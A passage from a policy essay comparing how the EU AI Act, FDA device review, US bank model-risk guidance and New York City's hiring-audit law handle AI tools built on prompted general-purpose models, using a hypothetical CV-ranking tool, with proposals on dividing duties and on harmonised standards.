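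Paul and Nandy propose monitoring after release as well. Their software checks for shifts in the output over 24 hours, and for changes to the documents, the prompt template or any fine-tuned additions to the model. It also tests for new capabilities every month. Depending on the signal, the provider repeats its robustness tests within four hours, adds a manual risk review within 48 hours, or carries out a full reassessment. They reserve the full reassessment for new capabilities, which is too narrow for Version B because a new document that made the tool rank older applicants lower could affect compliance without giving the model any new ability.

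The vendor also has to be careful about testing a new version on real applicants. Software companies often send some users to an updated product and compare results. Schnurr warns that for a high-risk system, authorities could treat this as deploying the modified version. The Act has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The vendor can avoid most of this difficulty by testing with fictitious CVs or, where data protection law allows, old applications.

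A plan takes a lot of work, and the vendor decides how much of it to do before the first sale. Schnurr points out that a broader first assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess later, but warns that too strict a threshold could discourage firms from improving their systems. That risk is smaller than it sounds for hiring tools, because their providers carry out the assessment themselves, and under the Blue Guide a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect. Version B's vendor would have to repeat nearly all its tests of the output after a model swap, but it should do that anyway.

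### Tools sold before the rules apply

A change plan helps a vendor much less if it relies on the exemption for tools already on the market before 2 December 2027. Such a tool may never have had a conformity assessment in which to plan changes, and it loses the exemption if its *design* changes significantly. The Omnibus recitals, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), are not entirely consistent about how much the design can change. One sentence protects the tool as long as its design "remains unchanged", while a later one refers to "any significant change to the design". The second wording is closer to the Act itself and would leave room for minor prompt edits.

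Replacing the model would be hard to describe as a minor change. The vendor of Version A can keep the same parameters for years and remain exempt. If Version B uses a closed model, its exemption may last only until the maker retires that model.

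## The same assumptions in medical device, banking and hiring rules

The difficulty of regulating prompted models could come from how the EU wrote the AI Act or from the models themselves. American rules help separate the two explanations because regulators there deal with the same models under laws that are not based on the Act. The closest comparisons are federal review of medical devices, federal guidance on the models that banks use, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

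### Reviewing a device for its stated use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices that pose more than a low risk before anyone can sell them. It reviews each device for the intended use its maker states, so the maker's own words matter about as much as they do under Article 3(12). A new heart valve normally needs clinical trials, but most devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

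The company behind UpDoc, a diabetes app, took the easier route, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows how narrow a stated use can be. The app is for adults with type 2 diabetes whose healthcare provider has already set an insulin plan. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them what dose the plan prescribes. The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether people could use the app safely, and the summary marks clinical studies as "Not applicable".

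It is unclear whether UpDoc is an authorised device built on a language model. The company calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Another law firm, McGuireWoods, dates the clearance letter to 23 December 2025. But in September 2026 a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices.

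The two statements are probably compatible. In Steptoe's account, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's summary never mentions a language model, so the agency seems to have cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to. That design keeps the dose calculation easy to test, but a correct formula would still produce a wrong dose if the model recorded "fifty" when the patient said "fifteen".

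Other companies want the model to do more of the clinical work. In late November 2026, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Harrison.ai's software, which uses a foundation model to draft radiology reports, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives the company closer contact with reviewers and a faster review, but doesn't allow it to sell the device.

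### Agreeing on changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer change its device without a new application if the FDA authorised that kind of change in the original one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

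UpDoc has such a plan. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists five: default values and clinical definitions, references to insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. Each new version must pass all the automated tests, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

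The list doesn't include replacing the language model or rewriting its prompt. A reworded greeting might count as an improvement to the interface, but a new model that interprets what patients report about their symptoms probably would not.

The AI Act also allows for planned changes, but the vendor of Version B, the prompted hiring tool, would both write the plan and assess it. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device is sold and can reject one whose limits are too loose. That review largely settles how specific a plan must be, which the Act leaves unclear, but it doesn't help a manufacturer foresee what a model's maker will do next.

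### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, considered how to oversee generative AI devices from design through use. The agency's work on a framework dates from that meeting, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. At another meeting in 2025, experts raised concerns about people using unregulated chatbots for mental health support, MedTech Dive reports.

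The agency followed with a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to its official FDA page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The existing device rules apply for now. Patients, clinicians and companies sent in hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* two weeks after the 19 October deadline.

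The FDA has never had to interpret Article 10, but the difficulties it describes are very close to the European ones. Generative devices may accept open-ended inputs, give different outputs for similar prompts, and change when someone updates the underlying model, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). RAPS adds that the bounds of a device's intended use may be uncertain and that visibility into a foundation model built by another firm is limited.

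The main idea of *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is to assess a medical device somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The first stage, benchmarking, uses reusable tests to measure the device's clinical knowledge, analytic ability and safety. The second stage is clinical confirmation, because a benchmark may miss problems with real users and workflows. A company could try the device on past patients' data, or run it in a clinic without letting its output affect care. The evaluation would cover the final product as the user meets it, and its depth would depend on how much the device does unsupervised and how serious its errors could be.

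The FDA also suggests that a model's maker could voluntarily give it confidential information in a "master file", as the maker of a gel capsule can for a drug that uses the capsule. A master file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Schnurr's proposal to send a supplier's most sensitive information to an authority works similarly. This approach suits medical devices better than hiring tools, because the FDA's reviewers decide whether to authorise the device and can use what they read. Version B's vendor carries out its own conformity assessment, so information sent only to an authority would not reach the people doing the assessment.

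Lenz has a more basic objection to the FDA's paper. A manufacturer should derive its pass marks from its design requirements, and the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Version B's vendor has the same problem when it has to decide what a correct ranking is.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit prompted models, whose behaviour can shift without deliberate redesign. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) points out that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the device. Lenz doubts that the FDA will adopt this approach because, in her experience, it has been reluctant to do so even where its own guidance allows it. A pilot called TEMPO already applies the approach to some extent. It exempts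 participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, and one of them offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports.

### Bank guidance that leaves generative AI out

American banks have long had to check the models they use for decisions such as lending. Under 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to validate a model by examining whether its design made sense (conceptual soundness), comparing its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis), and monitoring it in use. For a model bought from a vendor, the bank was supposed to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested it, and then validate its own use of the model.

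The federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three elements but is not enforceable. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

A bank could build a credit tool as a classifier trained on old loans or as a prompt to a general-purpose model. SR 26-2 covers the classifier but not the prompted tool, even if both make the same recommendation about the same borrower. The AI Act, by contrast, treats credit scoring as high-risk however the provider does it.

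The guidance could have accommodated the prompted tool better than the footnote implies. Where a theoretical examination is impractical, banks can use other evidence of conceptual soundness, such as comparison with other models. The guidance also allows for vendors that withhold code, data and methods. A bank should still try to understand the development data, but the guidance sets no quality standard for them.

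Outcomes analysis would be harder. A borrower may take two years to default, by which time the model's maker may have retired the version used to approve the loan. The bank could run the current model on old applications instead, but the model's training data may include some of the outcomes. If a company applied for credit in 2021 and collapsed in 2023, a model trained on data that mentions the collapse would look much better at predicting failure than it is. The bank would have to remove anything in the application that identifies the company, which is difficult if its business is unusual.

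Bankers have disagreed about what the footnote means. In American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the footnote leaves banks to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, while *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations for managing risk still apply. The footnote supports the second article's view that banks need controls, because it tells them to use their ordinary risk management for anything the guidance doesn't cover, but it offers almost no help in deciding what those controls should be.

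On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework for examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Like the AI Act, it ties risk to consequences rather than technique. For example, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

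Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that creates no new requirements and lists only steps a bank "may" or "could" take. Banks can document what a system is and isn't designed to do, and review this after a material change. They can adjust validation for varying outputs and for models that a third party continually updates. Their data governance can cover data created through prompts, outputs and the numerical representations used in retrieval, much of which falls outside Article 10.

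Its reach is also limited. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

### Does New York's definition cover a prompted model?

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The duty falls on the employer, so the vendor of Version B would not be directly responsible, although its customers would expect it to help.

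The law covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The city's rules narrow this phrase with two conditions:

1. The technique generates a prediction or classification, such as an assessment of a candidate's fit.
2. A computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters, in order to make the prediction or classification more accurate.

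Version A, the trained classifier, meets both conditions, since training consists of finding the weights that reduce its errors. Version B clearly meets the first, since the rules give a ranked list of candidates as an example of a covered output. Whether it meets the second is arguable. The vendor wrote the criteria, but the model determines which parts of a CV are relevant to them and how much weight each part gets. A vendor could object that no computer chose those weights to make this particular prediction more accurate, because the model's maker trained it to predict text and follow instructions.

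That objection probably fails. The condition requires only that a computer do part of the work, and a general-purpose model's training does improve its judgements about CVs, even if nobody had CVs in mind. The history of the rules also counts against the objection. An earlier draft had a third condition, that the inputs and parameters be refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, but the city dropped it. A vendor that trained nothing would have had a better argument under that draft.

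The rule might not cover a tool in which the model only extracts facts from each CV and ordinary software then gives ten points for a degree and five for a language. People chose the inputs and the weights, so the second condition may not be met. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, however, would treat both steps as one high-risk system.

Whether New York's law applies also depends more on how the recruiter uses the output. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives Version B's ranking and the recruiter's opinion equal weight may therefore need no audit, though outsiders would find it hard to prove or disprove that claim.

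### The impact ratio for Version B

The audit needs no access to training data. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}$$

Suppose Version B ranks 100 batches of 20 applicants and shortlists the top five in each. With invented results for the 2,000 applicants, the auditor might find:

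| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 0.79 |

The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so 0.79 would attract attention. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.92, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the tool's true ratio is above or below 0.8.

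The ratio also measures something different from the matched-pair test, which holds qualifications constant. The invented pairs described earlier would give a ratio of 0.93, and both figures could be right for the same tool. The audit can't show whether a low ratio is justified.

The rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, and these groups quickly become small. If 180 of 600 white men and 12 of 60 Black women made the shortlist, the ratio would be 0.67, but its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 1.1.

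For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide differences among the highest scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if all ten people who get interviews are men.

The rules give priority to historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use, and a new prompt has none. If the vendor rewrites Version B's prompt in March, the 2,000 results above come from a prompt no longer in use. An employer that shortlists a quarter of its applicants would need about 4,600 applicants, split evenly between men and women, to measure the new prompt's ratio to within about 0.1. Many employers will never receive that many under one prompt.

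The rules let an auditor use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, as long as the published summary explains why and describes where the test data came from. Running the old applications through the new prompt would be a sensible way to produce it. Several employers can also pool their historical data, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling works better for a tool that behaves the same everywhere than for Version B. Karvonen and Marks found that a company's details in the prompt can widen a racial gap, and an average over 30 employers could easily hide that.

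The law does not define when a changed tool becomes a different tool. An employer audited in January could therefore argue that it may use the March prompt until the following January without another audit. The EU's test for a substantial modification is hard to apply to a prompt edit, but it at least makes the vendor consider the edit's effects.

### Comparing the three regimes

| | Training data | Output testing | Monitoring in use |
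|---|---|---|---|
| FDA ideas for generative devices | Voluntary, confidential information from the model's maker | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation of the final product | Could replace some evidence before the sale |
| SR 26-2, for other bank models | Banks should understand the data but may not receive them | Comparison with real outcomes | Continues while the bank uses the model |
| Local Law 144 | Plays no part | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yearly audit, preferably on data from use |

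The technology causes most of the difficulty. American regulators also struggle with uncertain purposes, models whose workings buyers can't inspect, and changes made by suppliers. The dispute over original training data comes more from the EU's drafting. None of the American regimes has an equivalent of Article 10(3), which sets a legal quality standard for training data, so American regulators don't have to decide whether such a standard covers the text used to train a general-purpose model.

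Local Law 144 is the easiest to apply to Version B, partly because it requires so few checks. It doesn't cover age, disability or accuracy, and a tool that shortlisted people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. The bank guidance sets a higher standard for validation but excludes the tools that most need it.

The FDA's approach would work best because it would test the finished product for a stated use, have an outside reviewer approve the plan for changes, and keep checking the product after it is sold. But its part for generative devices is still only a set of discussion questions, and the one cleared product with a language model uses a fixed algorithm to set the dose. Version B's model does the ranking itself, and New York's audit is the only one of these checks that the law could require an employer to carry out on Version B today.

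## Proposals for fitting the rules to general-purpose models

However the AI Act is redrafted, Version B will be harder to assess than Version A, but lawmakers can decide which firm does the assessment and what counts as a sufficient one. The EU's institutions took several different positions on these questions before agreeing on the current rules.

### How the Act came to separate models from systems

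The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one, though they started from different ideas.

The Council's position of December 2022 concerned general-purpose *systems*. If customers could use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them. A provider could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines come close to reviving this rule, because paragraph 12 treats high-risk uses as intended unless the provider consistently excludes them.

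In June 2023, Parliament proposed duties for the makers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used. Makers would have had to examine their data sources for suitability and bias, reduce foreseeable risks, reach appropriate levels of performance and register their models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached the next month still required makers of ordinary models to provide documentation and a summary of training content, but only makers of models with systemic risk had to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

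*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a CERRE paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), attributes the separate rules for models to the arrival of systems such as ChatGPT. That explains Parliament's text better than the Council's, which ministers adopted six days after ChatGPT's release. The compromise also explains why nobody clearly has to check whether the original training data behind Version B are suitable. Parliament would have required the maker to examine them for bias, but the final Act dropped that duty.

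### Put the main duties on the model's maker

The argument for returning to something like Parliament's approach is practical. Only the maker can inspect the original data and, if the model is closed, change its parameters. There are also few makers and many vendors. If a model tends to favour the first CV in a batch, a thousand vendors might each pay to discover this, while the maker could find it once and correct it for all of them. Teichmann (2026) makes a similar point in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* about models that sometimes reproduce personal data from their training text. The maker can reduce this through further training or filters far more easily than a customer can.

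A maker can't foresee every use of its model, and it loses control of an open model once people download it. Schnurr warns that high-risk duties could in effect become general requirements for anyone who supplies AI components. Suppliers that find the duties excessive or uncertain might refuse to deal with high-risk providers, which would be particularly harmful in fields such as medicine.

A defender could reply that the maker needs to foresee only the uses under Annex III's eight headings. The maker could test its model on job applications, exam answers and loan files before release. These tests would be useful, but they would show only how the model behaves with the maker's prompts. A customer's details in the prompt can widen the gap between groups, so a model could pass the maker's test and still discriminate in Version B.

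The argument therefore supports requiring the maker to test for general weaknesses and disclose them, but it does not justify excusing the vendor from testing its own tool. Reviving Parliament's proposed duty to examine the data would probably help applicants less, because it is hard to predict from the original data how the finished model will rank them.

### Regulate only the high-risk use

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that high-risk duties should attach to concrete high-risk applications rather than to the pre-trained model. They were responding mainly to the Council's text. A versatile model has so many uses that managing all their risks would be close to impossible, and the cost of trying would favour the largest developers. Hacker, Engel and Mauer also proposed duties to cooperate and minimum standards for all large generative models, and they accepted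 that non-discrimination rules might apply to developers directly.

The final Act is fairly close to this position, since the vendor of Version B has all the high-risk duties and the maker has lighter ones. The drawback is that a firm of five people may have to answer for a model it can't inspect. Meyers and colleagues add that small providers may struggle to get every supplier to sign the written agreement, which could keep them out of high-risk markets.

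One reply is that a vendor that can't show its hiring software treats applicants fairly should arguably stay out of the market, whatever its size, because nobody has to sell such software. This is convincing for tests the vendor can run itself, but not for facts that only the model's maker knows, such as whether it recently changed the model.

American law leaves much of this to commercial pressure. Teichmann describes how employers and banks, which are legally responsible for their decisions, demand bias audits, documents and indemnities from their suppliers. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small vendor buying from a leading model maker usually can't. Regulating only the use therefore works much better if the law also gives the vendor a right to information, as the amended Article 25(4) begins to do.

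### Divide the duties by control and capability

Teichmann would divide duties according to which firm controls the relevant part of the system, which can foresee the harm, which benefits, and which is able to act. For Version B, these questions often have the same answer. The maker controls the parameters and has the expertise to test them. The vendor controls the prompt and knows that the tool is for hiring, while the employer decides whether a recruiter reads the CVs. All three firms benefit from the tool, so that question helps less in dividing duties, but it is a reason not to exempt any of them entirely. If only providers had duties, Teichmann argues, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it.

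These principles can also conflict. Suppose the maker replaces the model overnight and Version B starts to rank older applicants lower. The maker controlled the change, but only the vendor was well placed to foresee its effect on a shortlist. Teichmann would ask who controls the faulty part and can fix it. That could be either firm, since the maker could restore the old version and the vendor could rewrite its prompt. If each waits for the other, applicants keep losing interviews. In that situation, a rule that names one firm is better than a set of principles.

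Teichmann also reads more of this division into the Act than it contains. He says that Article 53 requires makers to adopt data governance measures before release, and that the maker, the vendor and the deployer share responsibility under Article 15. The first duty resembles Parliament's 2023 text but isn't in Article 53 as adopted, and Article 15 puts the duty on the provider of the high-risk system alone. His principles are therefore more useful for changing the law or writing contracts than for interpreting the Act.

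He proposes that the AI Office issue standard contract clauses under which makers would report newly discovered risks and help correct them. Makers of models with systemic risk would also track important uses of their models so they could warn affected firms, much as a manufacturer does in a product recall.

### Favour no one supply chain

A law is technologically neutral if a firm's duties don't depend on the technique it uses. Annex III largely meets this test because it lists uses. Article 10 does not, at least if it covers only Version B's test cases, because the vendor of Version A must also account for its training data. The rules for models aren't neutral either, because they use the amount of training computation to identify the riskiest models. Meyers and colleagues point out that smaller models are becoming more capable, and suggest the number of users as an alternative measure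 that is easier to apply and harder to manipulate.

They extend the idea to "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of organising suppliers and customers unless it has a good reason, such as clear accountability. The Act assumes a fairly simple chain from model maker to system provider to deployer, but the vendor of Version B might reach the model through a cloud platform. Microsoft's platform offered more than 1,700 models in 2025. Such a platform isn't clearly a distributor, because the Act's definition covers those who distribute systems rather than models, and it isn't obviously the provider of a model that other sellers also offer.

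Some suppliers don't know they are in the chain. If Version B searches the web for an applicant's former employer, the search service becomes part of a high-risk system only while the search is running. Schnurr notes that free web services usually have no open-source licence, so the exemption from the written agreement may not cover them. Read literally, the rules might require the vendor to sign an agreement with the search engine's provider.

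Meyers and colleagues would keep one firm primarily responsible before a system is sold, so that several firms don't repeat the same assessment. After the sale, every firm in the chain would have to ensure that it and the others had the information needed to comply with the law and resolve incidents. This would fill a gap in the Act, which doesn't require makers of models without systemic risk to exchange information about serious incidents with the firms that use their models. If one vendor discovered that a model ignored CVs mentioning a disability, another vendor using it might never hear about the problem. Meyers and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents, like those for software vulnerabilities and aviation safety.

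If every firm is accountable, each can blame another. The paper counters that fixed roles also encourage blame, because firms then dispute which role they occupy. That may be true after an unexpected failure, but it doesn't show that general principles would lead to faster repairs. A vendor needs to know which firm to call and how soon that firm must answer. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model platforms, supported the project, and they would benefit from narrower duties on suppliers. Even so, the proposal to keep one firm responsible before the sale and add a duty to share information afterwards is sound.

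### Replace the single assessment with continuous checks

The proposals above all concern who should do the work, while Paul and Nandy focus more on when it should be done. Their software applies 43 pass-or-fail checks before release, at release and while the system runs. Nine checks cover robustness, eight cover risk management, and data, human oversight and logging have seven each. The other five mostly cover the output.

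Each check needs a number, which the Act rarely supplies. For resistance to attacks, they calculate the required pass rate as

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest fall the provider will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose Version B's vendor claimed that its tool ignores hidden instructions in 95% of test CVs. If the vendor tolerates a fall of three points and uses a floor of 90%, the tool must score at least 92%. If the vendor had claimed only 91%, a score of 90% would be enough. A vendor that claims a lower rate therefore has an easier test, unless someone else sets a demanding floor.

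Paul and Nandy compared their software with manual audits of two systems, a financial advice chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The software found all eight problems that the auditors had found in the chatbot and all four in the generator. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours with the software instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged. The results are promising, but only the chatbot was high-risk, and most of its eight problems were missing records or procedures. Software can easily detect such gaps, for example when nobody has logged a setting or reviewed a new prompt.

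Judging whether a procedure is adequate is harder. The chatbot's owners reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. Whether this is right depends on what "detect" means. If 5% of answers are bad, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer, so 50 is only slightly too few. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, whatever that share is, requires checking about 370. Software can do either calculation, but a person has to decide which one protects the chatbot's users.

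The bias check has a similar weakness. It varies a user's apparent age, income, origin or sex and compares eight features of the answers, such as how cautious the advice is. The system passes if no feature differs significantly between groups. A provider could therefore pass more easily by testing fewer cases, so the check should also set a minimum sample size and a maximum acceptable gap.

Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a pass shows only that the system meets the criteria someone has written into the software, at the chosen thresholds. They leave classifying the system, quality management, registration and the conformity assessment procedure to people. Continuous checks are therefore a good way to enforce a change plan like the one for Version B, but a poor replacement for the first assessment, in which someone decides what to measure and how much error is acceptable.

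### What harmonised standards could settle

Technical standards could supply many of the missing numbers and methods without any amendment to the Act. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. After they publish it, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, as the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains.

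*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Providers can prove compliance in other ways, but a small vendor will probably prefer a method that authorities have already accepted.

For Version B, a standard could specify how many test cases each group needs, how many alternative prompts to try, and which tests to repeat after a model update. It could also list the records a vendor should request from its supplier. A standard can't change the law it supports, so it couldn't make the maker responsible for the vendor's system or override Article 10(6).

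Whether a standard suits both versions also depends on its form. In its request, the Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but it also allows specifications based on technology, process or method. A standard that lists steps for collecting and labelling training data would suit Version A, while one that sets tests for the finished ranking would work for both versions.

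Some of these choices are moral as well as technical. If a standard accepted a gap of two points between men and women, a technical committee would in effect have decided how much inequality an employer may tolerate. The committee includes companies, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profit organisations, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Outsiders may still find its work hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on 27 November 2026 for more openness.

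### The standards on data, bias and risk

The first standard, EN 18286, is ready, but it doesn't cover Articles 9 to 15. It supports Article 17, on quality management, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standard can help a vendor organise its work, but it doesn't measure how well a tool ranks applicants.

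The standards that matter more for Version B were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets |
| prEN 18229, in three parts | Logging, transparency and human oversight |

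It is not yet clear whether the drafts on data, bias and risk will deal properly with systems built on another firm's model. None of the ten subjects in the Commission's request is specifically about such systems. The request does include "datasets used to build AI systems", but this does not resolve the dispute over Article 10, because the phrase could be read to include or exclude the text used to build the underlying model. A useful standard would have separate provisions for providers that train a model, fine-tune one or only prompt one.

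International committees are working on subjects closer to Version B, including how to evaluate language-processing systems and the quality of generative AI output. CEN and CENELEC may adopt international standards for this purpose only if those standards are compatible with the Act, including its protection of fundamental rights.

The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, and the original deadline was April 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the public consultation is favourable, and dealing with comments in the next version. That is a reasonable response to the delay, but it means that if vendors object that the data standard doesn't work for prompted tools, the standards bodies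 could publish it anyway and correct it later.

### Which changes need a new law

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Make model makers examine their data for bias, or test for listed uses | New legislation |
| Remove the separate duties on model makers | New legislation |
| Make makers of ordinary models share incident reports | New legislation for a general duty, or contracts between particular firms |
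| Replace the first conformity assessment with continuous checks | New legislation |
| Use continuous checks within a change plan | The vendor's own decision |
| Explain which changes are substantial | Commission guidance |
| Set methods for measuring accuracy and bias | Harmonised standards |
| Specify notice of model updates, test results and access to logs | Contracts, with model terms from the AI Office |

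The dispute over whether Article 10 covers the maker's original data falls between these categories. The Commission could publish its interpretation, which most firms would probably follow, but only the Court of Justice or an amendment could settle the question.

The European Union's legislators could have done so in the 2026 amendments, but they left unchanged the disputed wording of Article 10, the accuracy duty in Article 15, the contents of Annex IV and the reassessment rule in Article 43(4). In the recitals, they attributed the burden on providers to delays, not to any mismatch between the requirements and general-purpose models. They gave the vendor of Version B a stronger claim to the maker's help but didn't say which of the maker's data, if any, the vendor must account for.
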